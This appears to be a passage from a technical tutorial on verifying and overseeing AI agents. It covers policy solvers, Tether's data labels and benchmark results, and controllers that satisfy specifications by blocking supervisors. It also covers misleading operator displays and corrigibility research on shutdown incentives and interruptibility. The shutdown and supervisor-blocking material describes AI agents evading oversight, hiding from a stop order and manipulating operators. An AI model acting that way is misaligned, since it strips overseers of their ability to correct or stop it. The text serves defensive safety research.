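R = (h is the report server) ∧ (m = GET ∨ m = POST).

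The solver checks whether any request satisfies R ∧ ¬M. A GET request cannot, because M allows all GET requests on this server. A POST request can if its path doesn't start with /drafts/, so the solver returns "satisfiable" with an example, such as a POST to /published/home, which shows the manager what the change would let through. If the agent narrows its request to posting under /drafts/, satisfying R ∧ ¬M would require a path that both does and doesn't start with /drafts/. The solver then returns "unsatisfiable", which means that M contains R.

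That answer covers every possible path, which no set of tests could. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the same reason for releasing a Z3-based verifier for its Common Expression Language, noting that a policy an AI agent writes to fit the existing tests may fail badly in production. Running the containment query in both directions shows whether a rewritten policy permits exactly the same actions as the original.

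Such queries are dependable only if the policy language is simple enough that an algorithm can always answer them. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this as one reason for OpenShell's move to Cedar, an open language for access rules. The other reasons are that Cedar is an industry standard and could later support rules about the order of events.

### Permissions that are harmless apart

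Containment can hold for each permission separately and still allow a leak. Suppose the manager's policy M lets the agent read contacts.csv, so that it can address the reports, and also lets it post to a public status page. Neither permission alone exposes the contacts, but an agent with both can read the contacts and post them, even though each action satisfies M.

To find this, the prover needs a query about combinations. It asks whether there is a file f and a host h such that

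MayRead(f) ∧ Private(f) ∧ MaySend(h) ∧ ¬Trusted(h).

The solver finds no valid h if the agent has only the first permission, and no valid f if it has only the second. If the agent has both, the solver returns contacts.csv and the status page. Each query therefore has to cover the whole policy, not just the new rule. *Policy Prover*, a guide to the OpenShell tool, mentions subtler interactions of this kind, such as when a second setting makes a read-only file system writable.

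The solver's answer means that the policy wouldn't stop the agent from leaking the contacts, not that the agent will leak them. If the rules cannot refer to the past, the manager has to withdraw one of the permissions altogether. If they can, a better rule would let the agent post to the status page until it has read the contacts.

*Sapien* (2026) argues that agents need such stateful rules, using the example of an agent that has to refund someone but learns the right recipient and amount only by reading the transaction history. A list of allowed payments written in advance can't express that limit. A stateful rule can require the agent to list the transactions first, then pay only a sender who appears in the past week's entries, and only an amount that appears there.

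### Tether: labels that follow the data

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) enforce stateful rules on agents that can run any command on a Linux computer. Every file and network address has a label, and in their main example the labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. The agent may upload a status report to GitHub, a public code-hosting site, but must not send out the company's server inventory. One rule allows an upload only if the file's label is Public.

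| Step | Inferred action | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Public | allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Sensitive | allow |
| Upload the report again | upload(report, GitHub) | Sensitive | refuse |

The first and third commands are identical, so a rule based only on the current command could not treat them differently. Copying the inventory through several temporary files makes no difference, because each copy passes the label on. Monitors that store a log of events instead of labels have to reconstruct the data's route, and according to Sistla and colleagues they can do so only over a fixed number of steps.

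The agent has a label too, because whatever it reads may reappear in what it writes. If T is the agent's label, σ(f) is the label of file f, and a ⊔ b is the higher of labels a and b, then reading f changes T to T ⊔ σ(f), and writing to f changes σ(f) to σ(f) ⊔ T. Copying a file does not change T, so an agent that copies the inventory without reading it can still upload public reports. Tether has 11 actions of this kind and a second set of labels, Trusted and Untrusted, that works the same way. Under the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, an agent that has read untrusted data can no longer obtain administrator privileges.

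None of the 11 actions lowers T. If contacts.csv is Sensitive, an agent that reads it cannot post to the status page for the rest of the session, even if the post has nothing to do with customers. Other information-flow systems include a declassification action that lets an authorised person lower a label. Sistla and colleagues left it out because their policy didn't need it, and say it would be easy to add. For the site manager, declassification would be equivalent to the drone operator's clearance and would require the same decisions about who may give it and how long it lasts.

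### What Lean proves about the policy

The designers write Tether's policies in the proof language Lean, so the proofs apply to the same rules that the monitor runs. Some proved properties hold for any policy. For example, adding a permissive rule can never cancel another rule's refusal, and if one policy includes another as required, nothing in the first can override a refusal by the second. A manager's policy could include a safety officer's rules as a required policy, so that the safety officer's refusals would take precedence.

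Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants of the specific 24-rule policy used in their experiments. One is that an agent whose label starts at or below Sensitive never rises above it. Of the 11 actions, only reading a resource and receiving data from the network can raise the agent's label. The policy permits these two actions only if the data's label is at most Sensitive. The agent's new label is the higher of its current label and the data's, so it also stays at or below Sensitive. Since every permitted action preserves this condition, it holds after any number of actions, by the same reasoning as Dijkstra's loop invariants. Another part of the proof shows that labels stay accurate as data moves, so a secret cannot reach the agent under another file's name.

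A language model wrote these proofs, which is harmless because Lean checks them. But the theorem takes the supervisor's labels as given. If the supervisor forgets to label contacts.csv and the default is Public, all seven invariants hold and the agent is allowed to post the file.

### Working out what a command did

The proofs are about actions such as "copy" and "upload", which Tether has to infer from the commands a computer runs. Its unverified half, Isolate, does this by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system and recording the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or send data. Isolate also holds each outgoing network request until the monitor has checked everything the command has done so far. If the policy permits all the inferred actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards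 them.

System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether anything from the first went into the second. Isolate assumes that it did. If a program has read one file before it writes, Isolate reports a copy, and if the program has read several, Isolate reports that it joined them. This assumption protects the limit but causes some needless refusals. For example, a text search across the whole disk opens every secret file, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them all.

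Sistla and colleagues tested the translation in two ways. They generated chains of file operations whose correct list of actions they knew, carried out each chain with randomly chosen commands, and compared the monitor's decisions on the correct list with its decisions on the translated commands. They also had a language model try to break the limits in ten tasks. The model succeeded 40% of the time against the first version of Tether and never against the third, by which time the researchers had fixed the gaps it had exposed.

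The threat model is demanding in some respects, since the attacker may choose every command the agent runs and knows the whole policy, but the attacker cannot alter the monitor. The guarantee also assumes that the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the network proxy, Isolate itself and Lean's runtime work correctly. The errors in Isolate were in the unverified layer around the proofs, like most of the errors that Fonseca and colleagues found. The fall from 40% to zero is encouraging, but it comes from testing, and the theorem does not cover actions that Isolate fails to report.

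### Measured results

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of realistic programming and system-administration tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. The agent did only its assigned task in some runs and also pursued a harmful side task in others. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a monitor for the programming agent Claude Code in which a second language model judges each command. They ran it once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

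| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The language model applied the written policy inconsistently: it sometimes allowed requests to addresses outside the permitted list, and it could give different verdicts on the same run. But the performance gap between the monitors depends heavily on the tasks. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with Tether's policy caught 143 of 145 harmful runs and blocked 1.7% of harmless ones, while Tether blocked 5.0% of harmless runs.

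The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can model every action. This excludes programs that keep running in the background, database operations, and harm that lies purely in the content of a permitted file. The 199 harmful runs from MonitoringBenchHonest share only four side tasks, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number. The designers also adjusted the policy when it blocked too much on benchmark runs, so the rate of false alarms could well be higher on new tasks.

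The effect of the false alarms on finished work is harder to work out, because the runs were recordings and an agent that met a refusal couldn't try a permitted way of doing the job. In 50 of the 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file that its task didn't mention, and in seven it had contacted an undeclared host. A supervisor might well want to know about both. The other 17 came from searches that opened secret files.

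Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand were harmful, 100,000 runs would include 100 attacks. At the measured rates, Tether would block all 100, along with about 4,700 harmless runs. A person reviewing the refusals would find roughly 47 false alarms for every real attack, and would likely get into the habit of clicking "allow".

### What other designs prove

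Several other systems also separate an unverified model from a checked decision, but their proofs cover different properties. Progent and AgentSpec, like Cedar, check each tool call against access rules without considering earlier calls. *The Same Zero* (2026) explains that Progent also uses a solver to determine whether a proposed policy change narrows or expands what the agent may do. Narrowing changes take effect automatically, while expanding ones need approval. This guarantees that the agent's permissions cannot grow without approval, but not that the starting rules were good.

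Dogwood extends Cedar with temporal logic over the history of tool calls, which allows rules such as "no payment before a listing". Sistla and colleagues could not run Dogwood on their benchmarks because the environment built for it supports only a restricted shell and Dogwood's policy language could not express useful rules for general commands. No direct comparison of completed tasks is therefore available for the two systems.

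*Soteria* (2026) checks a whole plan before the agent begins. The language model writes the plan as a small program, and the verifier Dafny tries to prove that every tool call meets its stated preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible run complies with the policy. A monitor can't guarantee that the plan won't get stuck, because it may have to block a forbidden step halfway through a job. Soteria requires someone to write an accurate contract for every tool, stating what it needs and what it does. Planning ahead also suits predictable work better than tasks like the refund, where the agent has to read something before it can know what comes next.

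*FAVA* (2026) addresses the earlier problem of turning a written task into rules. A language model converts the task into structured permissions, and a solver then uses them to decide which actions to authorise. The solver applies the permissions exactly, but if the model mistranslates the task, the solver enforces the wrong ones, as would happen with the wrong loading-bay formula for the drone. *Sapien* at least keeps hostile text out of this step, because its policy generator reads only the supervisor's request.

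Strict checks can increase the number of tasks an agent completes correctly. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied agents whose tools would carry out any well-formed request, including those the organisation's rules forbade, such as cancelling a booking that should have stood. The agents appeared to finish their tasks but left the records in a wrong state. Because a task completed in breach of the rules was a failure, fixed checks before each action significantly raised the success rate.

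### How permissions grow

Without intervention, an agent's permissions expand over time, because an agent that lacks a permission gets stuck and asks for it, but nothing prompts anyone to remove one it has stopped using. In NVIDIA's description of OpenShell, the policy changes as developers approve the agent's requests while it runs, and the system records each approval. The record is useful afterwards, but approvals that were each sensible may still add up to a set of permissions the supervisor would have refused at the start.

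Combinations of permissions make this worse. Ten permissions form 45 pairs, and 30 form 435. The manager who approves the thirtieth permission sees one line on a screen, but approving it creates 29 new pairs, any of which might pose the same problem as the contacts file and the status page.

Progent's test compares a new policy with the current one, so it detects each expansion but not how far a long series of approved expansions has gone. A containment query against a fixed outer limit, M, does detect this. The supervisor sets M once, and the agent can then gain and lose permissions within it without asking, but only the supervisor can change M. This seems the better arrangement if M includes queries about combinations of permissions and someone reviews it periodically.

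Proved invariants can limit how far an agent's rules may be loosened. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model drafts new rules using descriptions of the tools, harmless runs that the old rules blocked, and attacks that they missed. An administrator reviews the draft, and the system deploys it only if Z3 finds no way to violate a preset list of security conditions. Sistla and colleagues used a similar loop to write their benchmark policy, checking the seven invariants after each revision. They could loosen the rules enough to allow ordinary work, but not so far that secret data could leave the machine. However, an invariant limits only the behavior it specifies, and none of the seven restricts how many requests the agent may send, because Tether doesn't count actions.

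Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, suggest learning from people's past decisions. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, the system might safely automate them, and if people often overrule the agent, it may need tighter constraints. Tightening constraints in this way is sound, but automating approved actions assumes that somebody considered each one before approving it, which is doubtful by the fiftieth similar request. An action that people approved in one context may also be harmful in another, since they approved it before the agent had its later permissions.

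Granting permissions for a single task avoids much of the problem. When a benchmark task required writing to a protected folder, Sistla and colleagues allowed it for that task only and left the shared rules unchanged.

### What the rules cannot judge

Suppose the drone's images show a crack in tank 4, but the agent writes in its report that the tank passed. The agent has accessed only the files it is allowed to read and write. Every label is correct, and the report violates none of the policies in this section.

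Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that maliciously changes code in a file it has permission to edit. By their count, 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena can be judged only from the meaning of their content, so no formal monitor can judge them. Background programs and database operations are an easier gap to address, because Tether can detect them and either refuse them or ask the user, without modelling what happens inside them.

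*Sapien* reaches the same conclusion about policies in general, and points out that no exact rule can decide whether an email faithfully summarises a document. As a best effort, it gives such questions to AI judges with narrowly defined tasks. Sistla and colleagues also suggest adding classifiers for meaning. Any guarantee would then depend on the classifier's accuracy, as with the drone's perception network.

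Sometimes the supervisor can replace a rule about what the agent's reports mean with a rule about what the agent can access. The site manager cannot write a formula that makes reports honest, but can let the agent publish only from a folder it cannot write to. An engineer moves each report into that folder after comparing it with the images. The policy engine can enforce the access rule exactly, but the truth of the reports then depends on how carefully the engineer reads them.

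## Controllers that satisfy their specification by shutting the supervisor out

A controller can satisfy the specification "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold" by making an assumption false, as the grocery robot did by never trying to move again. If the assumption is about a person, the controller can make it false by preventing the person from acting as assumed.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare such a controller to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player shortly before the end. Their formal example concerns requests, r, and grants, g:

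(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

The left side of the formula assumes that requests keep coming and that no new request arrives while an earlier one is waiting for a grant. The right side requires a grant one step after each request. A system that never grants anything satisfies the formula, because after the first request either no more requests come or another arrives before a grant, and both break an assumption. If the requests were an operator's questions and the grants were answers, the system would satisfy its specification by never answering.

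GR(1) synthesis closes this loophole because it requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions, and here the system breaks a rule first. But the loophole reopens if the guarantee is only that each request eventually gets a grant, because a missing grant is then never a definite violation.

### A robot that blocks the way

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows the problem in slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool. The example is a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column. One robot starts at the lower right and must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. A second robot, controlled by the environment, starts at the lower left. At each step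 the second robot moves first, each robot can move at most one cell, and the two cannot share a cell.

If the second robot parked in the middle forever, no controller could do the task. The specification therefore assumes that the second robot visits the lower left and upper right corners infinitely often. A sensible controller would wait until the second robot had reached the upper right corner, then follow it up and turn left. Both robots could then come back down in the same way.

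The controller that slugs produced also waits for the second robot to go up. It then moves its own robot to the lower left corner and keeps it there forever. The second robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the formula is true. If the second robot does not set off immediately, the controller parks its robot in the middle passage forever. The controller's robot does not reach the upper left corner in either case, so its own task is not completed either.

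This happens because the standard algorithm lets a controller wait as long as an assumption remains unmet. The algorithm doesn't distinguish between waiting for the second robot to reach its corner and permanently blocking it from getting there. Majumdar and colleagues tried five maze sizes, and the standard algorithm returned a blocking controller for each. When they let the second robot move two cells at a time and jump over the first, so that nothing could block it, the same algorithm produced controllers that did the task.

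The mazes show that a designer shouldn't take a small controller as a good sign. In the original maze, the blocking controller has 10 states, while one that leaves the way open has 46. The mazes are all versions of one puzzle, so they don't show how common the problem is in practice.

### The same loophole with an operator

As an illustration, suppose the inspection drone may start a new round of the tanks only after its operator has reviewed the images from the last one. The drone can't keep working if the operator stops reviewing, so the designer writes

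GF review → (GF tank₁ ∧ … ∧ GF tankₙ).

A review requires a radio link. The drone can land behind the steel tank that blocks the signal and stay there. The operator then has nothing to review, so the left side of the implication is false and the drone has satisfied its specification without inspecting anything. It has also stayed out of every no-go area on its map, but the operator can no longer add a new area or give any other order.

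A system can also make an assumption about a person false while the person is still in contact with it. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) describes a flight stabiliser that adds small forces to the pilot's own. It guarantees a smooth flight if the pilot's inputs are well behaved, but those inputs depend partly on the forces the pilot feels. The stabiliser could therefore satisfy its specification by adding forces that provoke the pilot into erratic inputs.

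For the drone, the assumption might be that the operator answers every alarm within four seconds. The drone would make this false by raising 50 alarms at once. Because this is a safety assumption, the drone would then no longer have to meet even its safety guarantees, such as staying out of the no-go areas.

Tools that repair specifications after a failure could make this worse. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes methods that treat a run that breaks the assumptions as newly observed environment behaviour and weaken the assumptions to allow it. This is sensible if the wind is stronger than expected. But if the drone's own alarms overwhelmed the operator, the revised assumptions would include slow answers as normal, and the specification might have to guarantee less. Someone should check whether the system caused the failure before weakening the assumptions.

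### Keeping the assumptions within reach

One precaution is to use only assumptions that the system cannot defeat. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) requires that the environment be able to satisfy an assumption whatever the system does. A synthesis program can test this by swapping the roles of system and environment. The assumption "the operator keeps reviewing" fails the test because the drone can fly out of range. The designer gets a warning before the controller is built.

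But the test is strict enough that it also rejects the maze specification, since two robots in a narrow passage can always block each other. An assumption can also pass the test and still shut a supervisor out. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a system that must eventually grant every request but must not grant anything immediately after a "cancel" signal. No controller can do this if the signal never stops. Assuming that nobody ever sends "cancel" makes the specification achievable and passes the test, but the resulting system would ignore the signal.

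Majumdar and colleagues put the requirement on the controller instead. A controller is non-conflicting if, after every finite history it allows, the environment still has some way to continue that satisfies its liveness assumptions. Let L be the set of runs that are possible under the controller, A the set of runs that satisfy those assumptions, and pfx(L) the set of all finite beginnings of runs in L. The condition is

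pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ A).

For a single assumption that a happens infinitely often, this is equivalent to AG EF a, which means that from every point of every run (AG), some continuation eventually reaches a (EF). Reaching a once is enough because the condition applies again from there, so a can always be reached again.

The drone's condition is AG EF review, which means that a review must remain possible from every state the drone can reach. Flying behind the steel tank for 20 seconds doesn't violate this condition, because a review can still happen afterward, but landing there for good does, because no review can follow.

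To compute such a controller, Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth calculation inside the three nested ones of the standard GR(1) algorithm. A state in which the controller waits for an assumption now has to meet two conditions:

- Whatever the environment does, the controller can keep the next state among those that are closer to its goal or acceptable for waiting.
- At least one possible next state is closer to the goal.

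Repeating the calculation ensures that every waiting state has a path out. That path leads to the controller's own goal, so it might not satisfy the assumption if the drone could inspect the tanks without any reviews. The designer can prevent this by adding "a review happens infinitely often" to the drone's goals. This doesn't change which runs satisfy the formula, because the new goal is met whenever the assumption holds.

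The fourth calculation does not change how the worst-case running time grows. With N states and d alternating levels of nesting, the time grows as a power of N whose exponent is d/2 rounded up, which gives N² for both three and four levels. On the mazes, however, the new algorithm was about ten times slower, taking 201 seconds instead of 21 on the one with 20 rows.

### Why a formula about single runs is not enough

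A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs belong to the set. Removing some of a system's runs therefore never breaks a trace property. But removing runs can break AG EF review, which requires that review can be reached from every reachable state, so AG EF review is not a trace property.

For example, a drone might come back into radio range on every lap, where the operator may or may not review its images. The condition holds because at every point some continuation contains a review. If the only run left is the one in which the operator never reviews anything, the condition fails because no continuation contains a review. Majumdar and colleagues give the same argument using a six-state graph.

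The designer therefore cannot express the condition by adding another clause to an LTL formula. This is also the formal reason that meeting a specification differs from remaining under oversight. Whether a run satisfies an LTL specification depends on what happens in that run, while oversight depends on what the supervisor could have done instead. Two drones can make identical flights even though one operator saw no need to intervene and the other had no way to.

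*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides the general theory. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the system's complete set of runs is one of those sets. Every trace property has an equivalent hyperproperty, but hyperproperties can also express requirements that trace properties cannot, such as AG EF review.

The distinction matters for shields because an unverified planner chooses among the actions a shield permits, which removes some of the possible runs. The drone still stays out of a no-go area, because that is a trace property and holds for each run separately. AG EF review, which requires that review be reachable from every reachable state, may no longer hold, because the planner might never choose to return to radio range even if the shield always permits it. A proof about the shield alone would then rely on a return route that the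 drone never takes.

The designer could avoid this difficulty with a stronger safety property, such as requiring the drone to be in radio contact at least once every 20 seconds. A shield can enforce that by taking over in time. The drone loses some useful routes, but the requirement also sets a deadline for contact. AG EF review has no deadline, so a drone that came into range for one second a day could satisfy it.

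Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their condition, which assumes a maximally flexible environment. In the maze, the second robot might need to return to the lower left to recharge before going to the upper right. A non-conflicting controller could block that detour, because the model contains a direct route. A human operator is even less flexible, so a continuation that requires them to press a button during one particular second may exist only in the model.

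Auditors face the same problem when they read a log after the flight. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a list of actions cannot show whether a human was able to intervene, and that the record must also show who had the authority and how much time they had. The drone's designers could work out beforehand the states from which a stop order would take effect in time, and log at each moment whether the drone was in one. Janssen argues from constructed cases and has planned an experiment with expert panels, but reports no results yet.

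### Other ways to require cooperation

The 2014 paper by Bloem and colleagues lists four goals for a synthesized system:

- Meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
- Meet them as well as possible when the assumptions fail.
- Keep trying when success is not certain.
- Allow or help the environment to satisfy the assumptions.

None of the 11 approaches it compares achieves all four. For a supervised system, the advice to keep trying should apply to the limit first and then to the task. A drone that loses its operator should keep trying to stay out of the no-go areas, but it should probably stop inspecting tanks.

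*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* ranks levels of cooperation between a controller and its environment. It distinguishes what the controller can enforce from what it always leaves possible, separately for the assumptions and the guarantees. This gives 128 combinations, of which only 15 differ in meaning. The synthesis method picks the highest level available and moves up during operation if the environment makes a higher one possible. For LTL, its worst-case complexity is doubly exponential, as in ordinary synthesis.

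Suppose the drone no longer needs a review before each round. Four possible controllers then compare as follows:

| Controller | Satisfies the formula | Inspects the tanks regardless of reviews | Always leaves a review possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands behind the steel tank for good | yes | no | no |
| Inspects every tank with its radio off | yes | yes | no |
| Stays in range and inspects only after a review | yes | no | yes |
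| Inspects every tank and returns to range each lap | yes | yes | yes |

The last controller is clearly the best, but it may not be available. Neither of the middle two ranks above the other, and Bloem and colleagues leave such choices to the application. For a supervised system, the controller that waits for reviews seems clearly preferable, because nobody can stop the one with its radio off, even though it does all its work.

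Obliging games let the designer choose what must remain possible. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (Hausmann and Piterman, 2024) describes games in which the controller must always achieve a strong objective and always keep a weak objective achievable if the environment cooperates. Non-conflicting synthesis is the case in which the weak objective is that the assumptions hold. For the drone, a better weak objective might be "the operator orders a landing and the drone lands", since the operator needs that ability.

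Hausmann and Piterman solve the game by having the controller propose a complete future run that achieves both objectives. The environment can leave the run at any of its own moves, and if it does, the controller must propose another. The memory the controller needs grows linearly with the size of the weak objective, whereas earlier upper bounds were generally exponential.

### A supervisor who can act but is misled

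All these conditions can hold while the operator is misled. The radio and the stop button work, but the operator doesn't press the button because the screen shows an empty loading bay.

Security researchers have studied how one party's actions affect what another party sees. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, presents the core of their definition as a test. Take any sequence of actions α, and let purge(α) be the same sequence without the actions that should have no influence. The observer must get the same output in both cases:

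output after α = output after purge(α).

Noninterference is a hyperproperty because the test compares two runs. Suppose a drone's software must warn the operator within ten seconds when a fixed camera detects a crew entering the bay. In one run, the planner's route goes through the bay. The operator clears the drone to fly in six seconds after the crew enters, and the warning appears three seconds later. The software has met its deadline, and the timing looks like bad luck. In another run, the crew enters in the same way, but the planner's route doesn't go through the bay, and the warning appears after one second. If nothing else differs between the runs, the route has affected the timing of the warning, which can't be seen from either run alone.

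Software can check some requirements of this kind before the flight. Clarkson and Schneider show that if two finite runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation, the designer can model two copies of the system running side by side and verify an ordinary safety property of the pair. This squares the number of states, so the 24-state corridor model grows to 576 states. HyperLTL, a logic developed by Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and others (2014), extends LTL with formulas that compare several runs.

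Full noninterference between the drone and its operator would be the wrong requirement, however, because the operator's screen would have to look the same whatever the drone did. A blank screen would meet that requirement, but the operator relies on the screen to know where the drone is and when to stop it.

Rushby's report extends noninterference to cases where influence is acceptable only through particular channels. In its main example, an encryption device, messages may pass from the unencrypted side to the network only through the encryption unit or a bypass for address headers. The drone's designers could similarly let the planner influence the screen only through a reporting module that reads the sensors. When the planner moves the drone, the sensors register a new position and the screen shows it, which is acceptable. The planner has no other connection to the screen, so it cannot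 delay a warning.

The corresponding hyperproperty requires any two runs with the same sensor readings and orders so far to show the same screen, whatever the planner has computed. Rushby notes that specifying what the trusted components do is a separate problem. A reporting module that always showed an empty bay would pass the two-run test. The designer therefore also needs trace properties, such as that the displayed position is accurate to within two metres and warnings appear within one second. A short deadline also leaves less room for manipulating the timing.

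A sound requirement would therefore forbid false or late reports, and would forbid the content, order or timing of reports from depending on which decision would help the planner's route. It would still allow accurate reports to change the operator's mind, since that is their purpose.

The planner could still influence the operator by controlling what the sensors observe. If the drone carries the only camera, the planner can choose a route on which the camera never points at the crew. The operator then receives an accurate report that the camera has detected nobody, and the planner has not interfered with the reporting module. The designer can block the obvious cases by requiring the camera to sweep the bay before the drone asks for clearance. But a general rule would have to forbid choosing a route because of its effect on the operator's decision, and stating that rule requires a causal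 definition of control.

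## Designing agents that accept being stopped or corrected

A shield or monitor restrains an agent from outside, regardless of the agent's objective. Researchers have also tried to design the objective itself so that the agent has no reason to resist a stop order or mislead its operator. They call such an agent corrigible. Most of their theorems concern an idealised agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value. This idealisation makes proofs possible, but a trained planner only approximates it.

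### Why an agent can have reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose the inspection drone's planner maximises the expected number of tanks it inspects. A full flight covers 10 tanks, and there is a 30% chance that the operator will order a stop before the first one. The drone can avoid receiving the order by flying behind the steel tank, a detour that reduces the full flight to 9 inspections. The expected number of inspections is 0.7 × 10 = 7 if the drone stays in range and 9 if it takes the detour. The planner therefore chooses the detour, although nobody gave it a goal of staying switched on.

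Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that almost any objective gives an agent an incentive to resist shutdown, since it can usually achieve more by continuing to run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that whether an agent has this incentive depends on everything it values. An agent that also cares about people's wishes may prefer to stop when asked, and may take the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. This is a fair objection to the claim that agents in general will resist, but a designer who wants a guarantee still has to show that a particular agent won't.

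By Soares and colleagues' definition, a corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes or creates other agents. For the simpler case of an agent with a shutdown button, they set five criteria for its objective:

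1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It creates other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

Soares and colleagues reject penalizing an agent for manipulation because the agent would still gain from influencing its programmers, and would search for ways of doing so that the penalty's definition did not cover.

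### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed making the agent indifferent to being stopped. Suppose the designer counts a stopped flight as s inspections. Staying in range is then worth 7 + 0.3s, so the drone still hides if s is below about 6.7. If s is above 10, the drone would rather be stopped than finish, and might fly dangerously to make the operator stop it. A value between these works at the start of the flight, but the right value changes as the drone's prospects change.

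Soares and colleagues analyse a version that recalculates the credit. Let N be the value of the normal task and S the value of shutting down properly. After an action a, the agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

Staying in range now has an expected total of 10 for the drone whether or not the operator stops it, and hiding has 9, so it stays in range. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down after a press, and that it will not accept any loss in N, however small, merely to change the chance of a press.

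The design fails the fourth criterion. Before a press, the agent acts exactly as if no press could happen, so it makes no effort to prepare for one. For example, if it writes the software for a set of construction machines, it will not accept even a slight delay to make them obey the shutdown command.

It fails the third criterion too. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so E[N | no press] rises to 10. The credit gives the agent 10 after a press as well, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". The method fails the second criterion in a similar way, because the agent has an incentive to remove an existing arm that would press the button on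 heads.

A later proposal by Taylor, causal indifference, repairs these faults. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write its objective as

E[N | do(no request)] + E[S | do(request)],

where "do" means setting the request from outside instead of observing that it occurred. Holding the button unpressed does not change how the coin lands, so the arm gains nothing. The second term rewards the agent for being able to stop, which gives it a reason to build machines that can stop too. But neither form of indifference gives it a reason to tell the operator what they need to know.

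### Learning that ignores interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example with two options. One earns 1 per step but leads to a place where the operator can intervene, and the other earns 0.9 per step with no interventions. Each step of delay halves a reward's value, so without interventions the options are worth 2 and 1.8. If the operator intervenes at least half the time, the first option is worth at most 1.75, and an agent that takes interruptions into account will choose the second.

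Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own choices, not as something the environment does. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, its behaviour approaches what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents, which should learn the environment's dynamics "without learning the interruption pattern".

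Orseau and Armstrong prove that the standard algorithm Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that the agent does not learn to avoid interruption, but that a similar algorithm, Sarsa, is not. After each step, Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value using the reward plus the value of the best next action, even if the operator forces a different one. Sarsa uses the next action the agent takes, so forced actions lower its estimates. It becomes safely interruptible if its update samples the next action from the agent's own policy.

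The proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. Interruptions that always succeeded could prevent this exploration, so when someone presses the button, the agent yields only with a probability that rises towards 1. Under one schedule the proofs allow, that probability is 1 − 1/log t at step t, so the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. Other permitted schedules rise faster, but none reaches certainty in finite time. The method removes a bias from learning, which is useful, but a drone operator also needs a stop order that works the first time.

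### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent an incentive to seek supervision. The agent's objective is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who then decides whether the action goes ahead.

Suppose the drone is considering an action that is worth +10 to the operator with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Its options are worth:

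- Acting: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching off: 0.
- Deferring to a perfect operator, who allows only the good action: 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The operator's power to stop the drone is worth 4 to the drone itself, so it has no reason to disable the switch. Now suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

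8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e.

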